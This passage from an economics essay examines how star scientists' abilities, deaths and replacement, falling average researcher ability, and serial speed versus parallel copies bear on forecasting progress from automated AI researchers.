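Output remains unequal when credit is divided among co-authors. When *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* gives authors fractional shares of papers, the distributions for *Cell* and *Science* still have heavy tails. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with credit split among co-authors. They also removed individual collaborators from the records. The model still fitted, and no single collaborator made much difference to Q. But a laboratory head with a small share of the credit for 200 papers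 may have supplied the main idea for all of them or only the equipment, and no rule for dividing credit can distinguish these cases. Studies of how a scientist's unexpected death affects their colleagues come closer to showing what the scientist contributed.

Careers also differ in length. Two scientists who each publish two papers a year are equally fast, but if one leaves after three years and the other after 30, their totals are 6 and 60. *Publish or Perish* (2023), an analysis of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that researchers with higher measured ability have longer publishing careers. Because weaker researchers leave earlier, comparisons across career stages hide a steady fall in the quality of each person's work over time. A long list of papers is therefore some evidence of ability, even though much of its length comes from staying in research longer.

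The same selection affects Q. Sinatra and colleagues' main sample contains only about 1% of the authors in their database, all of whom had survived at least 20 years of academic competition. Q probably varies more among everyone who starts out in physics. But not everyone who leaves does so for lack of ability. *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect* (Petersen, Jung and colleagues, 2008) modelled careers in which each step forward makes the next one easier, and many of them ended early because beginners are at a disadvantage.

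### Ability measured before the career

Measuring talent before people have a grant, a laboratory or a reputation avoids many of these problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. They followed all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000, and counted their mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. By "talent" they mean problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether from innate ability or practice.

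Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Extrapolating from these rates suggests that a contestant with a perfect 42 would have about twice the publications and three times the citations of one with the average score of 16. These figures are approximate because most contestants never published any mathematics. They also partly reflect that high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians at all. Points on the hardest problems were the most informative about later output.

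Differences of two or three times are much smaller than Shockley's 50. But everyone in the sample was already among the best young problem-solvers in their country, so the study doesn't directly measure the gap between them and an ordinary mathematician. Contests also differ from research, because their problems have known solutions, which students must find within hours and without help. The relationship between ability and output could well be stronger than the one between scores and output.

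The differences were larger for the highest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule report that a gold medallist who went on to a mathematics doctorate was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme. That estimate rests on very few people, because only about 0.2% of the contestants, or about nine, won a Fields Medal. A small lead in ability can also make a large difference to the odds of winning a prize reserved for the very best in a field, so the 50-fold ratio doesn't measure the difference in ability.

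Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. By the study's estimates, that is about the same loss as scoring 12 points lower, which is more than a standard deviation. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of the gap is due to worse universities, better-paid work outside mathematics or more intensive training for the contest. But if circumstances explain even half of the gap, two people with the same ability can have very different records.

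### Copying a top researcher

A few people account for much of the recorded output of science. In Lotka's data, 11% of the authors had 54% of the entries. The Olympiad results are good evidence that ability is part of the reason. But to set q for AI researchers, a forecaster needs a different quantity, which is how much each copy of a top researcher would produce if there were thousands of them.

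Part of the top researcher's record is luck, which copies of that researcher would not inherit. Suppose someone picks a physicist for a single paper with ten times the typical number of citations. Given the variances that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, that physicist's Q will on average be only about 1.5 times the typical value, and each copy's next paper will on average have the same 1.5-fold advantage. If the choice is based on 20 papers instead, more than 80% of the advantage (measured in logarithms) carries over.

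Some of the remaining inequality in output comes from the researcher's position rather than the person. A thousand copies of Abderhalden would need a thousand laboratories full of assistants to publish 346 papers each, and they could not all attract the attention that one famous chemist does.

Human researchers' output isn't an upper limit for AI either. Evolution and schooling produce people with uneven abilities, and in Shockley's model one weak step lowers a researcher's entire output. If a developer found an AI researcher's weak step and doubled the chance of success at it, the output of every copy would double, as long as the copies weren't duplicating each other's work.

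## What happened when leading scientists died or were dismissed

One way to measure how much a leading researcher contributes is to look at what changes when that person dies or is dismissed. Comparing a star's colleagues with other scientists doesn't work, because stars choose able collaborators and able people seek them out. A famous biologist's co-authors might have published more than average without her. Studying collaborations that end in the ordinary way doesn't work either, because scientists often stop working together when a project has stopped producing results.

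A sudden death ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, and so does a political purge, such as the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists from German universities. Economists call these events natural experiments because they are roughly equivalent to removing scientists at random.

A natural experiment still needs a comparison group, because scientists' output changes as they age and the number of published papers grows every year. Suppose a star's co-authors publish 20 papers a year before the star dies and 21 afterwards, while similar scientists whose collaborators lived go from 20 to 23. The death then appears to have reduced the co-authors' output by about 9%, from an expected 23 papers a year to 21. Economists call this method difference in differences.

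These comparisons mostly measure spillovers, meaning one researcher's effect on others' output. They usually leave out the papers that the star would have gone on to write.

### What a star's co-authors lose

The best-known study of this kind, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), found that after 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly, their co-authors' quality-adjusted publications showed a lasting fall of 5 to 8%.

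Azoulay and colleagues chose the stars from 10,349 elite scientists, roughly 5% of the American academic life-science workforce. Each met at least one of seven criteria. Four reflected success over a whole career: research funding, citations, patents and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The other three recognised scientists who had shown great promise earlier: early-career prizes, appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator, and MERIT awards from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

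They then kept the 248 who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. Obituaries suggested that colleagues could have expected 136 of these deaths. The remaining 112 stars died at 57 on average, after publishing about 140 papers each.

The co-authors all held faculty posts at American medical schools, and each star had an average of 47. Azoulay and colleagues matched 96% of these co-authors with co-authors of stars who had not died. The matches had similar career ages, publication records and histories of working with their own star. To adjust for quality, the study weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal's articles.

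After a star's death, co-authors produced 8.2% less than matched scientists. Part of the drop came from the end of joint papers, but the co-authors' output without the star also fell, by 5.3%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the co-authors never recovered. Grief would probably have caused an early drop followed by a recovery. When the economists gave the matched scientists invented dates of death, the effect disappeared.

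A fall this large is surprising given how slight most of the relationships were. The median co-author had written only one paper with the star, and the last joint paper was on average nine years old. The fall wasn't clearly larger for close collaborators than for casual ones, so losing the star's help in the laboratory can't be the whole explanation.

Stars might have helped their co-authors through connections or through ideas. If they helped through connections, the losses should have been larger when the star had ties to NIH grant panels, when the star linked many other scientists together, or when the co-author was a former trainee. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear difference in any of these cases.

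There is better evidence that co-authors lost a source of ideas. Output fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose papers overlapped most with the star's in subject, compared with 6.5% among the rest. (The paper's text gives 12.2% for the closest quarter, but its regression results suggest this is only their additional loss relative to the rest.) Co-authors of the most highly cited stars lost about 11%, and co-authors of other stars about 3%, although that difference is only weakly significant. The star's grant income made no difference to the loss. The study still couldn't rule out some kinds of favouritism, such as a star's influence over journal editors.

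### The total loss from one death

A loss of 5 or 8% per co-author adds up because a star has many co-authors. If 47 people each lose 8.2% of their output, the total loss is 3.9 times what one of them normally produces, or about 2.5 times if papers written with the star are left out. In the year of the death, the average co-author published papers worth 19 impact-factor points, so the larger total comes to roughly 70 points a year, the equivalent of seven articles in a journal with an impact factor of 10.

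On a simple count of papers, a star's death reduced scientific output more through the papers co-authors no longer wrote than through the papers the star no longer wrote. Stars had published about 140 papers by the time they died, 1.6 times as many as their co-authors' 88, but they had also been working for about eight years longer.

The sum could be too high because it applies the same percentage to every co-author and counts a paper twice if two of the star's co-authors wrote it together. It could also be too low because the list of co-authors leaves out most people outside American medical schools, as well as students and postdoctoral researchers who never became faculty members there. Stars probably influence some of these people more than they influence established professors.

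### Who takes the star's place

Azoulay and colleagues ended by suggesting that when one group of scientists shrinks after a death, another might slowly expand. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by following research topics instead of people. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

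The study covered 452 eminent life scientists, or "stars", who had died while still active, at a median age of 61. About half had died after a long illness and 41% suddenly. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, a search algorithm used words and keywords to find closely related articles. Each cluster counted as a small subfield. One, for example, contained 72 articles related to a 1998 paper from the biologist Ira Herskowitz's laboratory on how yeast forms spores. The study compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 subfields built around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

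After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Because the collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, the total rose by around 5%, although this estimate is imprecise and excludes the star's own papers.

The additional papers were also unusually influential. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each one by long-run citations among all biomedical papers published in the same year.

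| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero, so almost all of the increase came from papers in the top quarter. Most of the authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield. They seem to have added new approaches without replacing the old ones.

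Hardly any of the stars could have directly blocked these people from entering the subfield while alive, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. After a star died, entry rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4% in those of the less cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders were reluctant to compete with a leading figure in that person's own subfield. Former collaborators may also have kept some of them out. Among the most eminent stars, entry increased where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, and showed no sign of increasing where many had.

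The deaths suggest that a star's absence harms a subfield much less than one would guess by looking only at the co-authors. They don't show that science was better off without the stars. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they were writing papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, and a scientist's last few years don't reliably show what he or she contributed over a career.

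### Helpful scientists and ordinary inventors

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, distinguished helpfulness from productivity in a study of 149 immunologists who had died. He measured helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked a person in the acknowledgements of *The Journal of Immunology*, and productivity by citations and by papers weighted for journal quality. He classed 35 as "all-stars", who scored highly on both, 28 as "mavens", who were helpful but of average productivity, and 17 as "lone wolves", who were productive but of average helpfulness. The other 69 stood out on neither. He matched each of the 149 to a living immunologist with a similar record.

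Co-authors' quality-weighted output fell by 16% after the death of an all-star and by 14% after the death of a maven, relative to the change after the death of someone who stood out on neither measure. The deaths of lone wolves had no distinguishable effect. The co-authors of all-stars and mavens published about as many papers as before, but the papers were less good. The effect was greater when the dead scientist had given criticism and advice than when they had provided materials or technical work.

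This looks like bad news for the idea that brilliance alone lifts other people's work, but 17 lone wolves are too few to settle the matter. The all-stars were also much more productive than the lone wolves, with more than twice as many citations on average, so the two groups differed in more than generosity. The mavens are more informative. They had fewer than half as many citations as the lone wolves, and their co-authors still missed them badly. (Some of the acknowledgements may have been flattery, which Oettl recognised as a problem.)

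Losing a collaborator can do harm even if that person was not exceptional. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. Most were not stars, and they had applied for an average of 2.5 patents. The study matched each of them with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and number of patent applications, then compared the two sets of surviving co-inventors.

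Eight years after an inventor died, surviving collaborators were earning 4% less than the comparison group, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. Most of the lost patents were ones they would have made with the person who died. The losses were greater when the two had worked together intensively. Jaravel and colleagues argue that inventors learn over several projects how to work with each other, and that survivors have to start again with someone new.

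Collaborators therefore lost a larger percentage of their output after the death of an ordinary inventor than after the death of a star scientist. Patents and papers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a big drop in a colleague's output doesn't by itself show that the person who died was brilliant. Stars differ more clearly from ordinary inventors in how many people they affect. Each dead inventor had about three surviving co-inventors, who together lost the equivalent of a little under half of one inventor's patents, while the 47 co-authors of a star together lost the equivalent of 3.9 people's papers.

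### Colleagues in the same building

The evidence mostly suggests that a star's greatest influence is not on the people in nearby offices. In a study that Oettl describes, Fabian Waldinger (2012) looked at German scientists whose colleagues the Nazi government had dismissed. He compared changes in output across whole departments and among scientists within a department who shared a specialism with those dismissed. He found no evidence at either level that losing colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive.

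This agrees with what happened after sudden deaths. In *Superstar Extinction*, co-authors at the star's own institution fared no worse than those elsewhere. Jaravel and colleagues also followed inventors who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but had never patented with that person, and ruled out disruption of the firm as the main cause of the survivors' losses. They add that George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2015) also found that direct collaborators mattered, in a study of mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

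Gaining a star might affect a department differently from losing one. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl followed university departments over time and found that hiring a star didn't raise the productivity of the existing staff overall. Colleagues working on related subjects became more productive, but those working on unrelated subjects became less so. The main benefit was that departments recruited better people afterwards, especially middle-ranking departments.

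### From human stars to AI researchers

Technology companies often place a very high value on exceptional people. Oettl quotes Alan Eustace, then a vice-president at Google, who said in 2005 that a top engineer was worth at least 300 times as much as an average one. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook put the ratio at 100 for someone exceptional in their role. One could argue from such ratios that if AI researchers were as far above the best humans as the best humans are above everyone else, even a modest number of them would transform research.

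The studies of deaths mostly measure what stars did for other people, so they support the first step less than the damage to science after a star's death seems to suggest. In the idea production function, a researcher's quality, q, is about how much progress that researcher makes. A scientist could make enormous progress alone without affecting anyone else's publication record, and some of the lone wolves may have done so.

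A defender of the argument can reply that spillovers come on top of the star's own work, so leaving out either understates a star's value. *Superstar Extinction* gives figures for both. A star's own papers equal the output of 1.6 typical co-authors, and the papers that the 47 co-authors would not have written without the star equal the output of another 2.5, for a total of about four. The typical co-author was also above average, since 28% of the co-authors and their matches belonged to the same elite group of 10,349 scientists as the stars. The ratio of a star to an average researcher should therefore be higher than four. How much higher depends on the value of the star's discoveries, which a count of papers largely misses. The reply shows that stars matter, but it doesn't support a ratio close to 100 or 300.

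The second objection is that other people can replace a star. After stars died, outsiders moved into their subfields and wrote highly cited papers there, so a good part of what the stars would have done may have happened anyway. If the same is true of AI researchers, some of their discoveries would be ones that others were about to make.

There are two good answers to this. First, replacement worked because able people in other fields gave up other work to move. One star's subfield can recruit this way, but thousands of subfields can't all do so at the same time. Second, the equation describes the rate of progress, so timing matters. If a better researcher finds in 2030 what others would have found in 2035, technology is further ahead for those five years and later work can start from a higher level.

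The replacement results may also apply poorly to AI research. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research requires expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for access to it probably favour insiders. Frontier AI research depends on huge computing clusters, so it looks more like those fields than like biology done in small laboratories.

Human stars seem to keep outsiders away just by being eminent, presumably because outsiders see a risk to their careers. That risk wouldn't keep AI researchers away, because a developer can assign them to a problem whoever else is working on it. Human researchers might well stay away from a field full of superhuman AI researchers, and the field would then lose whatever different ideas they would have brought. That loss would be serious if the AI researchers all thought alike.

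The third objection is that removing one researcher is very different from adding thousands of identical ones. Suppose 100 equally good researchers work in a field and λ, the parallel exponent, is 0.5. Removing one slows progress by about 0.5%. If each extra researcher added another 0.5% of the original speed, adding 10,000 would make progress 51 times as fast. According to the equation, it would be only about 10 times as fast, because later arrivals increasingly duplicate each other's work.

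The hiring evidence is another reason for caution, because a department that hires a star benefits mainly by attracting better recruits who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Science as a whole therefore gains much less than the department. A developer that can copy its best AI researcher doesn't need to attract recruits, so this benefit of human stars has no obvious counterpart in automated research.

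The best reply is that the copies could work on different topics. The 452 scientists in the 2019 study were active in 3,076 subfields, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no articles in common. Apparently, thousands of excellent researchers could work in medicine before any two of them had to share a topic. But spreading copies across topics works only if a copy is equally good at every topic, and much of a human star's value seems to come from deep knowledge of one. It also works less well for research on AI software, which probably has fewer separate topics than medicine.

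Extrapolating from human stars to superhuman researchers is harder to defend, because every study here compares humans with humans. Co-authors of the most highly cited stars lost more than co-authors of other stars, which hints that the benefits of ability are still rising near the top of the human range. But the difference might be due to chance, and a comparison of two groups of eminent biologists can't show what happens when ability is far above theirs.

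Spillovers to human colleagues might even shrink. The co-authors who lost most were those whose work was closest to the star's, presumably because they could use the star's ideas most. If an AI researcher's ideas were too advanced for human colleagues to build on, its discoveries could be very valuable but do little to help their research. Other copies of the same system could still use those ideas, so most of the spillovers would go to them.

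## Whether falling average ability makes ideas look harder to find

A field that grows quickly has to take people it would once have turned away. Suppose a country already employs its 100 best chemists and decides it wants 1,000. The 900 it adds will probably be less able on average, so output per chemist will fall even if chemistry has become no harder. Anyone who only counts chemists will attribute the whole fall to ideas getting harder to find, and their estimate of the difficulty exponent β will be too high.

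In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) argue that falling average ability has made ideas look harder to find in the United States. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers roughly halved between 1960 and 2021. According to the abstract, the fall in research productivity is half as large as earlier work had found. The paper is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

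### Working out ability from pay

Nobody has records of how able every researcher was in 1960, so the two economists infer ability from careers and earnings. They use a Roy model, in which people choose the job that best suits their abilities.

Each person in the model has a general ability that makes a degree worthwhile, an ability at research, and an ability at other graduate jobs. People decide whether to go to college, and graduates then decide whether to become researchers. A graduate's pay is their units of ability times the going rate per unit. The mix of abilities in the population stays fixed, but changes in wages and in the costs of each choice alter who ends up in research.

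Many scientists and engineers don't do research, so Ekerdt and Wu count researchers by using a national survey of graduates to find what share of each occupation does research, then applying those shares to census data. In their November 2024 draft, researchers rose from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. The increase came from growth in graduates, who went from about 10% of the labour force to 37%, even as the share of graduates doing research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%.

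Pay provides evidence on whether the additional people were weaker. If colleges admit the top third of the population instead of only the top tenth, the range of ability among graduates extends much further down, so their pay becomes more unequal. Earnings did become much more unequal, both among researchers and among other graduates.

People who switch between research and other work are probably close to indifferent between the two, so their pay offers another clue about the marginal researcher. After adjusting pay for gender and race, Ekerdt and Wu find that people about to leave research earned 5.2% less than those who stayed, and that people about to move into research earned 13.4% more than those who stayed in other graduate jobs. The marginal researcher therefore seems weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate in other work.

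Finally, a computer searches for the distribution of abilities that best reproduces the job shares and pay patterns. The best fit implies that average researcher ability fell by 52.6%. The expansion of college accounts for nearly all of the fall. Competition between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised the average, because research took a shrinking share of graduates.

Resampling the data changes the estimate by only a few percentage points, but that range reflects sampling error, not uncertainty about the model. The estimate also covers only changes in who does research, so it would not include a rise in everyone's ability from better schools or nutrition.

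### What dividing by wages corrects

Bloom and colleagues did not simply count people in the first place. For chips and for the whole economy, they divided research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree, and called the result the number of effective researchers. A laboratory that spends $1 million when such men earn $100,000 has ten effective researchers, whether it employs ten ordinary graduates or five stars on twice the pay. (They don't use this measure everywhere. For health, as an essay in an OECD collection notes, they count scientific articles or clinical trials.)

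This corrects for researchers being better or worse than other graduates, but not for a fall in the ability of graduates as a whole. Suppose a country starts with 100 researchers who earn $10,000 each, as other graduates do. Later it has 1,600 researchers with half the ability. Someone with the original ability would now earn $40,000, so each of these researchers earns $20,000 and the country spends $32 million.

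If other graduates are still as able as before, they earn $40,000. Dividing $32 million by $40,000 gives 800 effective researchers, which is right. But if other graduates have also become half as able, they earn $20,000 too, and the division gives 1,600, which leaves out the fall in ability.

If college expansion caused nearly all of the decline, the American record looks much more like this last case. The right number to divide by is the price of a unit of ability, which nobody can work out from average wages without already knowing how able people are. Ekerdt and Wu also compare Bloom and colleagues' effective researchers with their own plain headcount. The two grew similarly after 1960, as one would expect if dividing by wages removed little of the fall.

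### Correcting β

In the same example, correcting for falling average ability changes the returns to research, r. Headcount rose 16-fold, which is four doublings. Average ability halved, so research effort rose only 8-fold, or three doublings. Suppose technology quadrupled over the period and grew at the same rate at the end as at the start. Its two doublings then took three doublings of effort instead of four, so β/λ falls by a quarter and r rises by a third.

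| How the calculation treats ability | Equivalent rise in headcount | Doublings | β/λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 16-fold | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Halves it, inside the exponent | 8-fold | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Halves it, outside the exponent (λ = 0.5) | 4-fold | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row applies if less able researchers do as much work as others but choose worse problems. Quality is then outside the exponent, so halving it has the same effect as losing three-quarters of the headcount, and r doubles. Ekerdt and Wu treat ability as a quantity of labour, which puts it inside the exponent, so their correction would be too small if ability mostly affects judgement.

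The November 2024 draft gives an example for the American economy with λ = 1. Technology grows at 1.5% a year and the number of researchers at about 2.6%, which gives β = 1.72. In that draft, ability falls by an estimated 48.9% over 57 years, or about 1.2% a year. Subtracting this from the growth in researchers leaves effort growing at about 1.4% a year, which lowers β to 0.93. The newer estimate, a fall of 52.6% over 61 years, is also about 1.2% a year, so it would hardly change the result.

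Weaker diminishing returns mean faster long-run growth. Once research employs a constant share of the workforce, average ability stops falling, and technology grows at r times the growth rate of the population. With population growth of 1% a year, the correction raises long-run growth from 0.58% to 1.08%, or 1.85 times. After 138 years, an economy growing at the higher rate would be twice as rich as one growing at the lower rate.

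I would not lean on the exact multiple.

The draft uses a growth rate of 2.6% a year for the number of researchers, which amounts to a little over a fourfold rise in 57 years, but elsewhere it gives the rise as about sixfold. With a sixfold rise, the correction would multiply long-run growth by about 1.6 and raise r from 0.48 to 0.76, instead of from 0.58 to 1.08. This matters because the simple loop begins to accelerate at r = 1, although neither figure is an estimate for AI software.

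Ideas still get harder to find after correcting for falling average ability. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu describe the correction as a move from fishing out a pond to standing on the shoulders of giants, because it raises φ from −0.72 to 0.07. But β is then 0.93, so with constant effort the growth rate would still nearly halve each time technology doubled. Chips are a clearer case. If the ability of chip researchers had fallen by 1.2% a year from 1971 to 2014, the 18-fold rise in research effort would shrink to about 11-fold, and r would rise from about 5 to about 6.

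### How far to trust the estimate

The most obvious objection is that pay is a poor guide to research ability. Universities often pay by rank, some researchers accept less money for more freedom, and a discovery can be worth far more to the world than to the person who made it. A 2025 study of researchers' productivity beliefs inferred productivity from how much researchers would pay for additional inputs, rather than from salaries, and found a very skewed distribution. If pay understates the differences between researchers, average ability may have fallen by more than half, so relying on pay could make the fall look too small as well as too large.

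A more damaging problem is that pay can become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they attribute the entire increase in the spread of graduates' pay to selection. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less. They did not subtract that increase, arguing that it mostly reflected conditions in those workers' own jobs. According to the sensitivity figures in the July 2026 appendix, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller if a tenth of the increase among researchers and other graduates had a cause other than selection.

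The model also assumes that general ability does not affect which graduates become researchers. A graduate who barely got into college is as likely to go into research as one who came top of the class, if both have the same relative talent for it. This seems implausible if doctoral programmes pick the strongest students. Most of the weaker graduates would then have taken other jobs, and research would have suffered less than the model implies. However, pay inequality rose nearly as much among researchers as among other graduates, which would be surprising if few of the weaker graduates had gone into research.

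Some evidence doesn't depend on pay. Ekerdt and Wu compare two groups of young Americans, surveyed from 1979 and from 1997, who took a military aptitude test. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Their 2024 draft also cites a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002. Both results support the claim that average ability fell, but neither shows that it halved.

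Research also became open to people who had once been excluded, which could have raised average ability. To test this, Ekerdt and Wu attributed every difference in representation and pay between groups to ability and none to discrimination. When they split workers by gender and race, the estimated fall in average ability was 53.1%, almost the same as before. When they split workers by birthplace, the estimated fall since 1970 was 31.7%, compared with 37.6% assuming immigrants and people born in the United States had the same average ability. They regard the 31.7% estimate as an extreme case, since it implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than 95% of American-born workers.

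### The burden of knowledge

Newer researchers could produce less without being less able. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) proposed that knowledge becomes a burden as it accumulates, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or specialise more narrowly and depend on larger teams.

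Patent records are hard to interpret as evidence of falling ability. Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patents. This is consistent with a decline in ability, but newer inventors also have less experience in any given year. Ekerdt and Wu note that if the burden of knowledge has changed how much inventors gain from experience, that change could account for part of the gap.

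β estimated from headcount is too high if newcomers are less able. But if they have more to learn because earlier researchers discovered more, progress has made research harder, and the effect belongs in β. This burden of knowledge doesn't easily explain lower scores on an aptitude test, so it probably isn't the full explanation.

### Why copies don't dilute ability

Human dilution depends on the share of the workforce that does research, not on the number of researchers. If the population doubled and the share stayed the same, there would be twice as many researchers with the same average ability. Average ability falls only when researchers are drawn from further down the ability distribution. The parallel exponent λ, by contrast, accounts for duplicated work, which increases with the number of researchers even if the share stays the same.

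Adding AI copies resembles population growth more than recruitment. Every copy of a system has the same ability, so a developer can greatly increase headcount without lowering average quality, q. Average quality would fall only if the developer ran smaller, weaker systems to have more of them.

Copies also avoid much of the burden of knowledge. Every human chemist has to learn chemistry separately, whereas a developer trains a system once and every copy starts with what it learned. Training may become more expensive as there is more to learn, but its cost doesn't rise with the number of copies. For both reasons, a β estimated from human headcounts could be too high for AI researchers.

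Raising every estimate of r for AI software by a third would be a mistake, though. The estimated fall in ability is an average for American research over six decades, driven by the growth of college attendance. As AI research expanded, it may have drawn in weaker people, or unusually strong ones from physics and mathematics. If average ability in the field rose, correcting for that would lower r.

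## Thinking faster compared with adding researchers

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and then doubles its computing power. It could run 20,000 copies, or it could run the same 10,000 at twice the speed. Both options double the amount of thinking done per day, but in the idea production function, extra speed increases the output of new ideas more than extra copies do whenever λ, the parallel exponent, is below 1.

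### Why speed escapes the parallel penalty

If everything in a research field happened twice as fast, including the experiments, arguments and dead ends, a year's events would take six months. Researchers would duplicate each other's work exactly as much as before, and ideas would get harder to find at the same points in the field's progress.

If the whole research process runs s times faster, a year's progress takes 1/s of a year, so progress per calendar year rises s-fold. Serial speed therefore multiplies everything else in the equation:

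growth rate of A = θ × s × N^λ / A^β

Employing s times as many researchers multiplies progress by only s^λ. To match the effect of researchers thinking s times as fast, a developer therefore needs s^(1/λ) times as many researchers. The same is true of matching an s-fold increase in researcher quality, if quality is outside the exponent.

With λ at 0.4, fifty times as many workers make about 4.8 times as much progress (50^0.4). That is roughly what the original workers would achieve if everything ran five times faster. Matching a fiftyfold speed-up would take almost 18,000 times as many workers.

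| λ | Speed-up equivalent to 50 times the researchers | Headcount multiple that matches a 50-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 460,000 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 17,700 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 270 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

The penalty comes partly from duplication and partly because some work has to happen in order. If every step of a fifty-step proof depends on the one before, fifty mathematicians can't work on the steps at the same time. But one mathematician who thinks fifty times as fast can finish a year's work in about a week.

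The derivation requires the whole research process to run faster, but a faster AI researcher only reads, plans and writes code in less time. A training run still takes as long as the hardware needs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI said that research teams which used to launch experiments overnight could instead get through several rounds in a working day. That can only be true of experiments that finish within an hour or two. Faster thinking alone gives a developer a gain of at most s.

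### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

Running a language model faster also costs more money per token. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve dozens of conversations at once, so operators process many together, which is called batching. Larger batches make each token cheaper but each conversation slower.

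*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives figures for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on a single server with eight chips. The server can handle about 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, for about $21 per million tokens. It can also handle 100 users at 6 tokens per second each, for $9.41. (A cluster of 96 chips brings the cost down to $0.26, so the single server illustrates the trade-off better than it does current costs.)

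Each user can also be treated as an AI researcher. The hundred slow researchers produce more than twice as many tokens in total as the 16 fast ones. But progress is proportional to speed multiplied by headcount^λ, so the fast researchers make about 36% more progress at λ = 0.4, while the slow ones make 27% more at λ = 0.7. The two groups make equal progress when λ is about 0.57.

The same calculation works for any price of speed. If running each copy k times as fast makes each token m times as expensive, each copy costs k × m times as much per day, and a fixed budget pays for that many times fewer copies. Progress therefore changes by a factor of

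k / (k × m)^λ

Commercial prices give a rough idea of m. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic initially charged up to six times the standard rate to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed. Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both later charged double the standard price for the same speed-up. If λ is 0.4, a research team on a fixed budget would make about 15% less progress by paying six times the standard price for this speed-up, but about 31% more by paying double. These prices include any profit the companies make, so a developer running its own models would face a different m.

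Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation nevertheless recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and batch processing. This is good advice for most customers. Fifty unrelated bug fixes don't duplicate each other, so λ is effectively 1 and cheap, slow copies get the most done. The advice is much less obviously good for a developer whose copies are all trying to improve the same algorithm.

### How fast one copy can run

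An operator can speed up one copy by using smaller batches or by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has fewer parameters to read. But the chips then have to exchange results many times for every token, and each exchange takes time, so beyond some point adding chips no longer helps.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a model of the trade-off between speed and cost that includes limits on arithmetic, memory, and communication between chips. Its main result, according to Epoch AI's summary, is that speed falls with the square root of model size and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, which is how quickly a chip can read its memory. A model four times as large therefore runs at about half the speed, and doubling the speed again takes eight times the memory bandwidth. If better AI researchers are also larger models, the same hardware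 has to be split between quality and speed.

Software can get around some of these limits. In speculative decoding, a method that uses less computation drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes this as using extra computation and memory to gain speed. The standard version doesn't change the distribution of the large model's answers, so the speedup need not reduce quality.

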